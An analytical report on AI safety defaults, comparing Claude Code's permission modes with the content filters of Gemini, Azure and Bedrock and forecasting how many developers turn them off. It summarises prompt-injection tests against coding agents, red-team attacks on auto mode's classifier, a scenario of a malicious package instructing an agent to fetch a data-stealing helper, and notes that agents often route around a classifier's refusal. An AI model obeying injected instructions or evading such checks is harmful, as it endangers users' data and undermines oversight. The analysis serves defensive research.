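The results are compatible with the 89% from the tester study, because Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous whatever the user had intended. Deleting a colleague's old files, by contrast, is dangerous only because of whose files they are. A user who read the prompt might have noticed the wrong name, since they knew what they meant by the request. This is the strongest argument for keeping some human approval, although approval helps only if users still read the prompts.

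Automatic review reduced successful attacks on Codex. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% in its Auto-review mode. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode's classifier adds. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

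The programmer Simon Willison, writing the day after Anthropic's announcement, accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts but wanted independent confirmation of the results. He noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. A malicious software package could also contain instructions for the agent to download a harmless-sounding helper that steals data, and he could not see how any version of auto mode would catch this. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

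### The change of default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to choose it, which gave administrators time to review the change. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, including Enterprise, in recent versions of Claude Code. Administrators can turn it off, and organisations that Anthropic has set up for US health-privacy rules still start with manual approval. In June 2026 GitHub let administrators block bypass mode, a looser setting, in Copilot's command-line tool and in the VS Code editor (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

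The new default, auto mode, also suspends any allow-rules people had set under the old default that were broad enough to run any code. Claude Code restores these rules when the user leaves the mode. Up to 48% of command-line users may have had such a rule in June.

People who had chosen bypass mode as their default kept it, though Claude Code may have asked them once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic has not published how many agreed, or what share of sessions now start in bypass mode. It quotes one customer, the payroll company Gusto, as saying it adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to skip the checks altogether. The opt-out rate has also become harder to define, because a user who leaves the default auto mode for manual approval may be doing so to be more careful.

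## Which safety settings in AI APIs can developers loosen, and how many do?

Loosening the safety settings in an AI API mostly puts the people who use the finished product at risk, whereas someone who turns off a coding agent's permission prompts mostly risks their own files and accounts. API developers also control only part of the protection. When a company hosts a model and sells access to it, several safeguards apply between a user's message and the answer, and most of them either can't be turned off or can be turned off only with restrictions.

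### The layers of protection in a hosted model

Suppose a company builds a homework chatbot on a hosted model, and a pupil asks it to write a threatening message to a classmate.

The model will probably refuse because its maker trained it to turn down requests like this. The developer can steer the model further with system instructions (standing directions such as "talk only about schoolwork"), but no safety setting removes the training.

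If the model writes the threat anyway, a filter may still stop it. A filter is a separate program that checks the text going into or out of the model. Customers cannot change some filters. On Google's cloud platform for businesses, the fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and personal information that could identify someone, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Safety settings let developers choose how readily the other filters block text.

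Developers can also add opt-in protections. Google sells Model Armor, which screens messages for attacks, malware and harmful content. Google Cloud also suggests having a second, cheaper Gemini model check whether each message or answer is safe. Both options add cost and delay.

Turning off the adjustable filters therefore removes one layer of protection. The pupil would most likely still get a refusal, but it would depend on the model's training alone, because the fixed filters don't look for threats to a classmate. In its comparison of the layers, Google Cloud warns that determined attackers may still overcome that training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. It describes the adjustable filters as robust against jailbreaks because they work independently of the model.

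### How Google's Gemini filters work

Google's *Safety settings*, the current developer guide for its Gemini AI models, lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreak attempts. For each category, the filter rates the likelihood that text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Developers can choose a threshold for each category in every request.

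| Setting | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | Text with a high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | Medium or high probability |
| Block most | Low, medium or high probability |

The ratings measure how likely content is to be harmful, so a strict setting can still miss the worst material. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be rated more likely to be violent than "The robot slashed me up", though most people would find the second sentence more disturbing. By default, the filters on Google Cloud also score how severe the harm would be, and block content if either score reaches the threshold. The Google Cloud filters check only the model's answers, while those in the Gemini API also check what the user sends.

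When a filter blocks something, the developer's program gets no text back, and the model gets no feedback about the block. In the current Gemini API, the request fails with an error that gives the reason, such as "safety" or "jailbreak". In Google Cloud's version, the answer comes back empty, with a list of ratings. In one Google Cloud example, the filter removed an entire answer that had a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43.

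A developer who has not planned for blocked messages sees a chatbot that sometimes returns an error or a blank reply. If the filter blocked harmless text, this looks like a fault in the product, as a failed certificate check does. Ahmed and Iyer (2025), in *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions*, acknowledge that the filters sometimes block harmless text and that this is especially annoying in a conversation. They advise developers to test their settings on a set of harmful messages and a set of benign ones to see how much of each the filter catches.

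Some blocks remain whatever the developer chooses. Google always blocks what it calls core harms, such as content that endangers children. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, a post on Google's developer forum, RandomGuy complained that the models still would not help with strong language in fiction after the writer had turned off the safety settings. A reply pointed to the core protections, but the model's training could equally have caused the refusals, and a user cannot easily tell which did from the output alone.

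### Google turned the filters off by default

In 2024, Google's documentation for the Gemini API listed "Block some" as the default safety setting in every category. This setting blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, and developers could loosen or tighten it for each request.

Google changed this default in September 2024, when it released updated versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that Google would no longer apply the filters to these models by default, "so that developers can determine the configuration best suited for their use ...". By late 2025, Google's documentation listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models and "Block some" for the rest. The current guide lists "Off" as the default for Gemini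 2.5 and all later models, including those Google now recommends for new projects.

The reason Google gave in 2024 does not explain much, because developers could also choose their own configuration under the old default. The change affected developers who had not chosen one, and Google in effect chose for them. A developer who had never opened the settings lost the filtering just by changing the model's name from an original Gemini 1.5 model to the updated version.

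The current guide gives a different reason for leaving additional filters off, "the model's inherent safety". This is a stronger argument, because if training has made harmful answers rare, a filter will mostly catch harmless ones, and developers will get false alarms for little benefit. But the guide gives no figures for how often the filters would have caught something the model let through, so it is hard to judge whether this is true. Google Cloud's comparison is also more cautious. It recommends the defaults alone for "workflows where no malicious input is expected" and the adjustable filters as a base level of safety for user-facing applications. By that advice, the company with the homework chatbot should turn on the filter that Google leaves off.

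Google also loosened the model itself. In the same release, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick promised fewer refusals but said the models still upheld Google's content policies. Some developers were pleased, and Willison called the new filter default "a welcome change". Google did not say in the announcement how many developers had already turned the filters down, so we can't tell whether it was adapting to what most of its customers did or making a change few had asked for.

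Developers may also be mistaken about whether they have a filter. The late-2025 guide stated the new default in one paragraph, but another still described the settings as blocking content of medium or higher probability. Google Cloud's current page is also inconsistent. It lists "Off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but its instructions for calling the API directly mark the medium threshold as the default.

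### Azure requires approval to switch the filters off

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, sells access to models from OpenAI and others. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, its filters cover violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and by default they block anything of medium or high severity in both prompts and answers. Microsoft still has a default similar to the one Google dropped, although Azure's levels describe severity and Gemini's describe probability.

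Any Azure customer can make the filters stricter or loosen them until they block only high-severity content. Turning the filters off, or having them label harmful text without blocking it, requires Microsoft's approval. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply (Microsoft), and according to the instructions for the older version of Microsoft's portal, other customers currently cannot get an account team. Most developers therefore cannot turn the filters off. In the newer portal, developers can change the thresholds of the four harm filters but cannot delete them (Microsoft).

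The gate covers only those four categories. Azure's filters for jailbreak attempts and for copyrighted text and code are also on by default, but any customer can turn them off. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against some copyright claims over what its models produce, and in certain cases that promise applies only while the copyright filters are on. This is an unusual way to discourage opting out, because developers who turn these filters off may take on some of the legal risk themselves.

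Microsoft has made at least one default stricter. Jailbreak detection was off by default in May 2024, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, and is now on. A related filter, which looks for prompt injection in documents the model reads, is still off by default. It works only if the developer marks which parts of the prompt are documents, so Microsoft could not simply turn it on for everyone.

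Microsoft estimates that leaving its filters on adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check the text. A chatbot that checks both the question and the answer would be about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds slower, which few users would notice. An agent that makes dozens of calls for one task would be delayed by several seconds.

### Amazon's filters are mostly opt-in

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models through Bedrock. Bedrock's main filter, Guardrails, is opt-in, like Content Security Policy. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the developer creates a guardrail, chooses what it blocks and names it when calling the model. A guardrail can block hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, as well as topics and words the developer wants to avoid, such as competitors' names. The developer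 can also attach a guardrail to an agent or to a collection of documents that the model searches (AWS).

In 2026 AWS changed Guardrails in two ways that could have opposite effects on how many applications use them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a policy that lets an organisation apply a guardrail to every model call in all its accounts. Developers can add their own guardrails, and the call then goes through all of them. Two months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a way to run single checks without creating a guardrail. This suits agents, which may need different checks at each step. The API returns scores, and the developer decides whether to block, retry, log or ignore the result, so counting calls to it would overstate how many applications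 block anything.

Amazon's own Nova models also have built-in moderation. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), only organisations with approved business uses can loosen the settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Controls that prevent harm to children and protect privacy stay on.

OpenAI and Mistral, a French AI company, have also offered opt-in protections. Since 2022 OpenAI has run a free moderation service that rates text for different kinds of harm, but developers must call it and act on its ratings themselves. Mistral gave its API an option called `safe_prompt`, off by default, which adds a short safety instruction at the start of the conversation. This is weaker than a separate filter because it works only if the model follows the instruction.

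### Defaults, gates and logs compared

Providers also watch for abuse after the fact, and some let developers control the records they keep. On Azure, an automated system looks for repeated harmful use, and Microsoft may store a sample of a flagged customer's prompts and answers for its staff to read (Microsoft). Customers can apply to end the storage and human review, but the automated review may continue. This approval is independent of the one for the filters.

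Since 26 October 2026, the Gemini API has stored requests from new paid projects that use its older interface unless the developer opts out, as it already did for the newer interface (Google). Existing projects keep the setting they had. The stored requests appear in the developer's own dashboard, so this is a data-collection default, like telemetry.

| Protection | Default | Scope of a change | Gate | Logging |
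|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API filters (Gemini 2.5 and later) | Off | One category in one request | None | New paid projects store requests unless the developer opts out |
| Gemini filters on Google Cloud | Off | One category in one request | None for "Off" | Google may log prompts when its classifiers flag suspicious activity (Google) |
| Azure filters for the four harm categories | On, from medium severity | A model deployment or one request | Approval to turn off, none to change the threshold | Microsoft may store flagged samples for human review |
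| Azure jailbreak filter | On | A model deployment or one request | None | As above |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Off until the developer sets one up | One call, one agent or a whole organisation | An employer can make a guardrail compulsory | AWS has a separate abuse-detection policy (AWS) |
| Amazon Nova's built-in moderation | On | Four areas of content | Approval | As above |

Google Cloud lets only some customers use Gemini's "Block none" setting with stable models. This setting lets all text through but still returns the filter's scores, so developers can apply their own rules. Anyone can use "Off", which also lets all text through but returns no scores. The restriction therefore cannot reduce how much harmful text gets out, and it makes it harder for developers to replace Google's thresholds with better ones.

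### How many developers loosen the settings

Google, Microsoft and AWS document how to change these settings, but not what share of customers do. It is unclear whether anyone else has measured this, and the available evidence is anecdotal. In *Safety settings 2025 Update?*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer who had set every filter to "Block none" reported that all their services had failed because Gemini was again blocking answers it rated as medium for harassment. Several others described similar trouble. One later found that moving to another server solved it, and nobody established whether Google had changed anything. The thread shows that some developers built products that worked only with the filters off, but not how common this was.

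Ignoring the change of default would also distort any opt-out rate. Suppose 1,000 projects use Gemini under the old default. Developers have turned the filters off in 150, made them stricter in 30, and never touched the settings in the other 820, so the opt-out rate is 15%. If all 1,000 projects move to a newer model and nobody changes the settings, 970 will have no filter. Someone could then report that 97% of projects run unfiltered, although developers chose this in only 150.

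Public code would be an easy place to start counting, but the results could mislead. Researchers would need to know which model each project uses, because "Block few" loosens the filter on an original Gemini 1.5 model and tightens it on Gemini 2.5. A search would also pick up copied examples, which were very common among Android's configuration files. Most of Google's sample code sets the strictest threshold, "Block most", for one or more categories, apparently just to show how the option works. If developers copy these samples unchanged, a search might find many strict filters that nobody deliberately chose. As with curl, researchers would also need a count of all the projects that call Gemini, including those that rely on the default.

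Surveys would run into a different difficulty. A developer who last read the documentation in 2024 might sincerely report that the filters are on.

The providers could answer the question much better, because every request either specifies its settings or uses a default that the provider knows. Google could publish the share of active projects that had turned the filters down before September 2024, and the share that have turned them on since. Comparing the two would show how far the default determines the outcome, as the Firefox and Microsoft figures do for telemetry and login protection. Microsoft could report how many customers have applied to switch off its filters, how many it approved, and how many others have moved the threshold to high. It already shows each customer the number and share of their requests that the filters blocked (Microsoft), so it has much of the data. AWS could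 publish the share of model calls that go through a guardrail, counting separately the calls for which an employer made the guardrail compulsory.

Each provider would need to report figures for both projects and requests. Knowing what the unfiltered projects are for would also help. For example, a company that uses a model to sort reported posts for its moderators would have good reason to turn the filters off, because the model has to read and describe abusive text.

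These figures would not cover models that people download. People who run these models can alter them or leave out their filters, and no provider sees how often that happens.

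## What do the past rates predict for optional AI safety settings?

No provider publishes how many developers loosen its AI filters, so an estimate has to come from similar cases. *From Nobel Prize to project management* explains a method for this called reference-class forecasting. Someone using it to estimate the cost of a bridge starts from what comparable projects actually cost, which forecasters call the outside view. Planners normally take the inside view, which means listing the work and adding up its cost. The outside estimate is then adjusted if the new bridge differs in some way that matters.

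The predicted rate depends heavily on which past cases count as comparable. Android developers reversed the default on user-installed certificates in 0.78% of apps, while iPhone developers switched off App Transport Security in about two thirds. Conversable Economist (2023) quotes Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired the method: "Pick more than one reference class to which this problem belongs." If the classes give similar figures, the forecast is probably about right; if not, the forecaster has to work out why.

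### Four classes of protection

The rates at which developers switch off security defaults vary mostly because some defaults stop people's work and others don't. The earlier cases fall into four classes: defaults that stop work, defaults that don't, prompts, and opt-in protections.

| Class | Earlier cases | Range to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unobtrusive default, which rarely gets in the way | User-installed certificates on Android (0.78% opted out), login protection in new Microsoft tenants (under 20%) | 1% to 20% switch it off |
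| Obstructive default, which blocks working software and has a blanket switch | Android's block on HTTP (45.7%), App Transport Security (about two thirds) | 40% to 70% switch it off |
| Repeated prompt | Certificate warnings in the redesigned Chrome (38% clicked through), User Account Control in Vista (about 90% approved) | People let 40% to 90% of prompts through |
| Opt-in protection | Multi-factor login when it was optional (1.8% used it), Content Security Policy (21.9% of sites) | 2% to 25% turn it on |

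These ranges are rounded judgments, each based on two or three cases. Unlike the others, the range for repeated prompts gives the share of prompts that people accept, not the share of people who turn the prompts off.

All the ranges assume that the person who wants to change a setting can do it alone. They don't apply where someone else enforces the setting, as Google does with SELinux on Android.

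### Where the AI settings fit

| AI setting | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's adjustable filters (Gemini 2.5 and later) | Opt-in protection | 2% to 25% of projects turn one on |
| Bedrock Guardrails, where no employer requires them | Opt-in protection | 2% to 25% of applications use one |
| Azure's jailbreak filter | Unobtrusive default for most applications, obstructive for some | 1% to 20% of customers switch it off |
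| Azure's filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | Default behind a gate | Close to 0% switch them off, 1% to 20% loosen the threshold |
| Claude Code's permission prompts, before August 2026 | Repeated prompt that is also an obstructive default | 40% to 70% of users switch off many of them |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Unobtrusive default | 1% to 20% of new users move to bypass mode |

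Google turned Gemini's filters off by default, so the question is how many developers will turn them on, and there are reasons to expect that few will. Google advises developers to change the settings only if their application consistently requires it. Weinert wrote in 2020 that most small organisations "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". In the weeks when Microsoft turned on security defaults for more than 60,000 new tenants, only about 5,000 other tenants turned them on by choice.

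On the other hand, a developer can turn on a Gemini filter with a few lines of code, while a strict Content Security Policy may require rewriting a site.

Azure's jailbreak filter is the hardest setting to predict from past rates. Most developers may never notice it, but it can be a nuisance for the rest. Din (2026), answering a question on Microsoft's support forum in April about wrongly blocked requests, recommended first disabling the filters for jailbreaks and prompt injection, because they were "notorious for over-triggering on legitimate requests", and then applying to Microsoft for looser content filters. This is one volunteer's opinion, but like the old forum answers about certificates, it starts with the protections that a developer can remove without asking anyone.

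### Checking the method against coding agents

Coding agents are the only AI case with published rates. Someone making a forecast in early 2026, knowing only about Windows, browsers and phone apps, would have expected users to approve about 90% of the agent's prompts, based on Vista. They would also have expected 40% to 70% of users to switch off many of the prompts, because the prompts constantly interrupt work and a blanket switch is available.

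Claude Code's users approved 97% of prompts, slightly more than Vista's users did. Whether the second forecast was right depends on the measure. App scans record current settings, and the closest equivalent for Claude Code is the 48% of active command-line users who had a rule broad enough to run almost anything. That fits the forecast if Anthropic's figure is a share of all those users. The 62% who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" also fit, though that is a looser measure. But 25% of sessions started in bypass mode, well below the 40% or more that a forecaster would have predicted by applying the app rates to sessions.

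The method also missed the speed of change. A scan of Android apps gives one number for one date, while the share of Claude Code users with an allow-rule was growing by about a percentage point a week. A forecaster could not have used the older cases to predict when the share would level off, or that Anthropic would replace the prompts within months, though Microsoft had cut Vista's prompts in much the same situation.

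A forecast made after the results are known is weak evidence because it is easy to choose reference classes that fit them. Forecasting for auto mode is a fairer test because Anthropic has not published how many people leave it. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, the payroll company, the classifier has refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. If that rate is typical and sessions are independent, a regular user with 20 sessions a month has an 88% chance of at least one refusal, so the protection seems obstructive.

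But a refusal from the classifier rarely ends the work, because the agent usually finds another way or asks the user, whereas an app with a blocked connection fails. That is a reason to keep classing auto mode as an unobtrusive default and to expect a rate near the top of that class's range, with perhaps 10% to 20% of new users switching to bypass mode. The figure should exclude people who had chosen bypass mode before the default changed. If half of new users switch, the four classes are a poor guide to AI agents.

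### An illustration with 100,000 applications

The overall opt-out rate for a filter depends on how many applications it disrupts. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this, though the rates resemble earlier ones.

Suppose 100,000 applications use a model whose filter is on by default, with a blanket switch and no gate. In 20,000 of them the filter wrongly blocks legitimate requests often enough for the developers to notice. Two thirds of those developers switch it off, which makes 13,333 applications. Of the other 80,000, 1% switch it off for some other reason, which adds 800. The total is 14,133, or about 14%. In general, if *d* is the share of applications that the filter disrupts:

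opt-out rate = (2/3 × *d*) + (1% × (1 − *d*))

| Change to the example | Applications with the filter off | Opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,133 | 14.1% |
| A more accurate filter disrupts only 5,000 applications | 4,283 | 4.3% |
| Half of the disrupted developers who would have switched off use a scoped exception | 7,467 | 7.5% |
| Only one in ten of them uses a scoped exception | 12,800 | 12.8% |
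| The rate among undisrupted applications is 5%, not 1% | 17,333 | 17.3% |

Making the filter more accurate helps most. About 94% of the opt-outs in the original example come from the disrupted fifth of applications, so reducing the number of disrupted applications by three quarters cuts the opt-out rate by more than two thirds. A scoped exception, such as loosening only the self-harm category for one feature, could halve the rate if developers used it. The Android figures suggest that they might not, since about nine in ten of the apps that re-allowed HTTP used a blanket switch. The results in the last two rows of scoped exceptions in the table therefore depend more on whether the option is the easiest to find than on whether it exists.

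The two-thirds figure comes from iPhone apps and may be too low. It covers all the apps Wandera examined, including many that App Transport Security never disrupted, so the share among disrupted apps was probably higher.

The 14% could also understate how much harmful text gets through. Filters make most of their mistakes in applications where people discuss violence, sex or suicide for good reasons, and harmful requests may be more common there too. If the 20,000 disrupted applications received half of all harmful requests, about 34% of all harmful requests would reach an application with the filter off.

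### Who can see the switch

curl's developers do not learn when someone uses `--insecure`, but an AI provider receives every request along with its settings, and can refuse the request, close the account or change the default for everyone. Microsoft already monitors customers on Azure for signs of abuse, while certificate libraries have no similar monitoring.

This could lower the opt-out rate if developers expect someone to ask about an unusual setting, but there is no evidence either way. It does make the rate depend more on the provider. Google's change to Gemini's default affected more applications than any one developer's decision could. A forecast based on thousands of developers' separate choices can't predict a provider's decision like that.

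Providers also have a financial reason not to intervene. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) covers a filing made before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. In the first nine months of 2026, customers that Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement might affect its growth, but did not estimate how much of this revenue it would lose. Some of it may have come from those customers' legitimate use.

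### Filters make mistakes at random

A certificate check gives the same answer until someone changes the certificate, so a developer can find the cause of a failure, fix it and keep the check on. A filter estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and a slight change in wording can change the result, so there is often no equivalent fix.

Elhanafy (2025) described this problem while building an Azure agent meant to detect signs of self-harm and respond. The self-harm filter interfered with the agent. Elhanafy set the filter to block as little as possible and tried rewriting the agent's instructions, but the agent still sometimes ignored them or stopped before finishing. Developers in this position can only loosen the filter, ask for permission to remove it, or accept some failures. They might switch it off more often than developers switched off certificate checks, because certificate problems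 usually have a proper fix.

Random errors are also easy to miss in testing. If a filter wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, a developer who tries 50 requests before launch has a 95% chance of seeing no problem. If the application then handles a million requests a month, it will have about 1,000 wrongly blocked requests, and the developer may hear about them from annoyed customers. An application with 500 requests a month might never produce a complaint. Opt-outs would then be more common among large applications, even with the same filter and the same kind of content.

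### A few customers carry much of the traffic

Large applications matter more in AI than the older rates suggest, because a small number of customers account for much of the use. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, a company that researches private firms, about 11,900 customers provided 74% of revenue over the previous year, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

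If only those 11,900 customers switched off a protection, the opt-out rate would be 0.03% by customer count but 74% by revenue. Revenue is a rough stand-in for traffic, since large customers may pay less per request. Many of the 40 million customers are probably chatbot subscribers with no API settings to change. Even so, the rates by customer count and by traffic could differ greatly. The traffic rate might depend on what five companies decide, and past averages are almost no help in predicting that.

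It is also unclear who would do the counting. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months came through cloud providers. A developer who uses Claude through Amazon can add Amazon's Guardrails, so Anthropic's records might not show which protections the application has.

### Why a low opt-out rate says little about misuse

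A certificate check protects against an outside attacker, and the developer and the user both want the connection to be safe, even if the developer is careless. With a content filter, the user may be the one who wants the harmful answer, and a few developers may build products for such users.

Someone with bad intentions may not touch the settings. They can use an ordinary application with the filter on and try to get around it with a jailbreak, or misuse answers that no filter would block. Fried notes that some outside experts think much of the 5% to 7% of revenue from rule-breaking customers comes from distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions to train another model on the answers. A request to explain a piece of code looks the same whether or not the customer plans to do this, so a filter for hate speech or violence wouldn't stop it.

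In the example of 100,000 applications, suppose the developers of 100 want harmful output. If all 100 switch the filter off, they add at most 0.1 percentage points to the opt-out rate. The remaining 14% are developers who opt out because of faulty blocks or for other ordinary reasons. Improving the filter would lower the rate to about 4%, but all 100 would still opt out. The opt-out rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how much trouble a filter causes honest developers, but not of abuse.

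A protection can also stay on but do very little. Anthropic's paid testers had permission prompts switched on but stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. An Azure customer who sets every filter to block only high-severity content still counts as having filters on.

A setting can become more or less protective without users changing it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode's classifier would miss. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses,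 so neither 12% nor 7% is the miss rate in ordinary use. A count of users with auto mode on would not show that the classifier had improved.

### The case for adjustable filters

Some legitimate work requires reading or writing text that a filter is built to block. Google's guide gives the example of a video game, whose writers may want dialogue that the filter rates as dangerous. Microsoft lets organisations switch off harmful-content protection in its Copilot assistant for people who moderate content, investigate crimes or review legal evidence, because their jobs require them to read abusive material. Security researchers write attack code to test their own defences.

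Such an exception can be hard to get in medicine. On Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, a customer whose filter was blocking phrases that clinicians needed was told to open an urgent support ticket. The application would have to include risk assessments, evidence of compliance with US health-privacy rules, plans for encrypted storage and a full log of how staff handled transcripts. The customer was also told that clinicians should keep reviewing the transcripts themselves in the meantime.

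People who prefer fixed filters can reply that none of these cases requires a switch that anyone can use. A hospital, a police force and a games studio can all identify themselves, and only the organisation, not an individual employee, can change the Copilot setting. That reply works well for large organisations but less well for small ones. A two-person charity that runs a helpline chatbot has the same need as the hospital but can't produce the same paperwork. If the provider turns the charity away, it may move to a model it can download and run with no filter.

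### The case for fixed filters, and Europe's code

For the worst harms, a low opt-out rate is not good enough, because one person with the right instructions for a weapon could do great damage. Google already prevents Gemini developers from disabling protections against cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and harm to children, according to its *Understand and configure safety settings*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies set thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

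The European Union has written a similar idea into guidance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what providers should do about systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. Safety measures must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks or retraining to remove a model's refusals. Examples of these measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, limiting API access to vetted users, and offering tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk.

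The code does not forbid optional filters, and an optional filter could count as one of those tools. But a provider could hardly rely on it alone against a systemic risk, because the adversary might be a customer who can turn it off. Providers that follow the code must also explain to the EU's AI Office how their measures meet the standard and where they fall short, so a provider relying on an adjustable filter would have to justify it.

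The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show that they comply with the law in other ways, although the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026. An application that lets through a threat to a classmate causes real harm, but the chapter was not written for that kind of danger. Europe's code therefore supports fixed protections against catastrophic misuse and leaves most of the filters in this comparison to the providers.

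The main objection to fixed filters is that they make mistakes too, and nobody outside the provider can correct them. A biologist studying a dangerous virus may ask many of the same questions as someone planning to spread it. Samwald and colleagues encourage providers to reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that such precise measures take more work than blunt ones.

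A rule that users can't override can also lead them to turn off other protections. Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier that is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks. The user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. That is a sensible precaution for someone who does this once. But a user whose daily work involves an outside service that the classifier doesn't trust would run into the rule every day, and might switch to bypass mode, which removes the rule along with nearly every other check.
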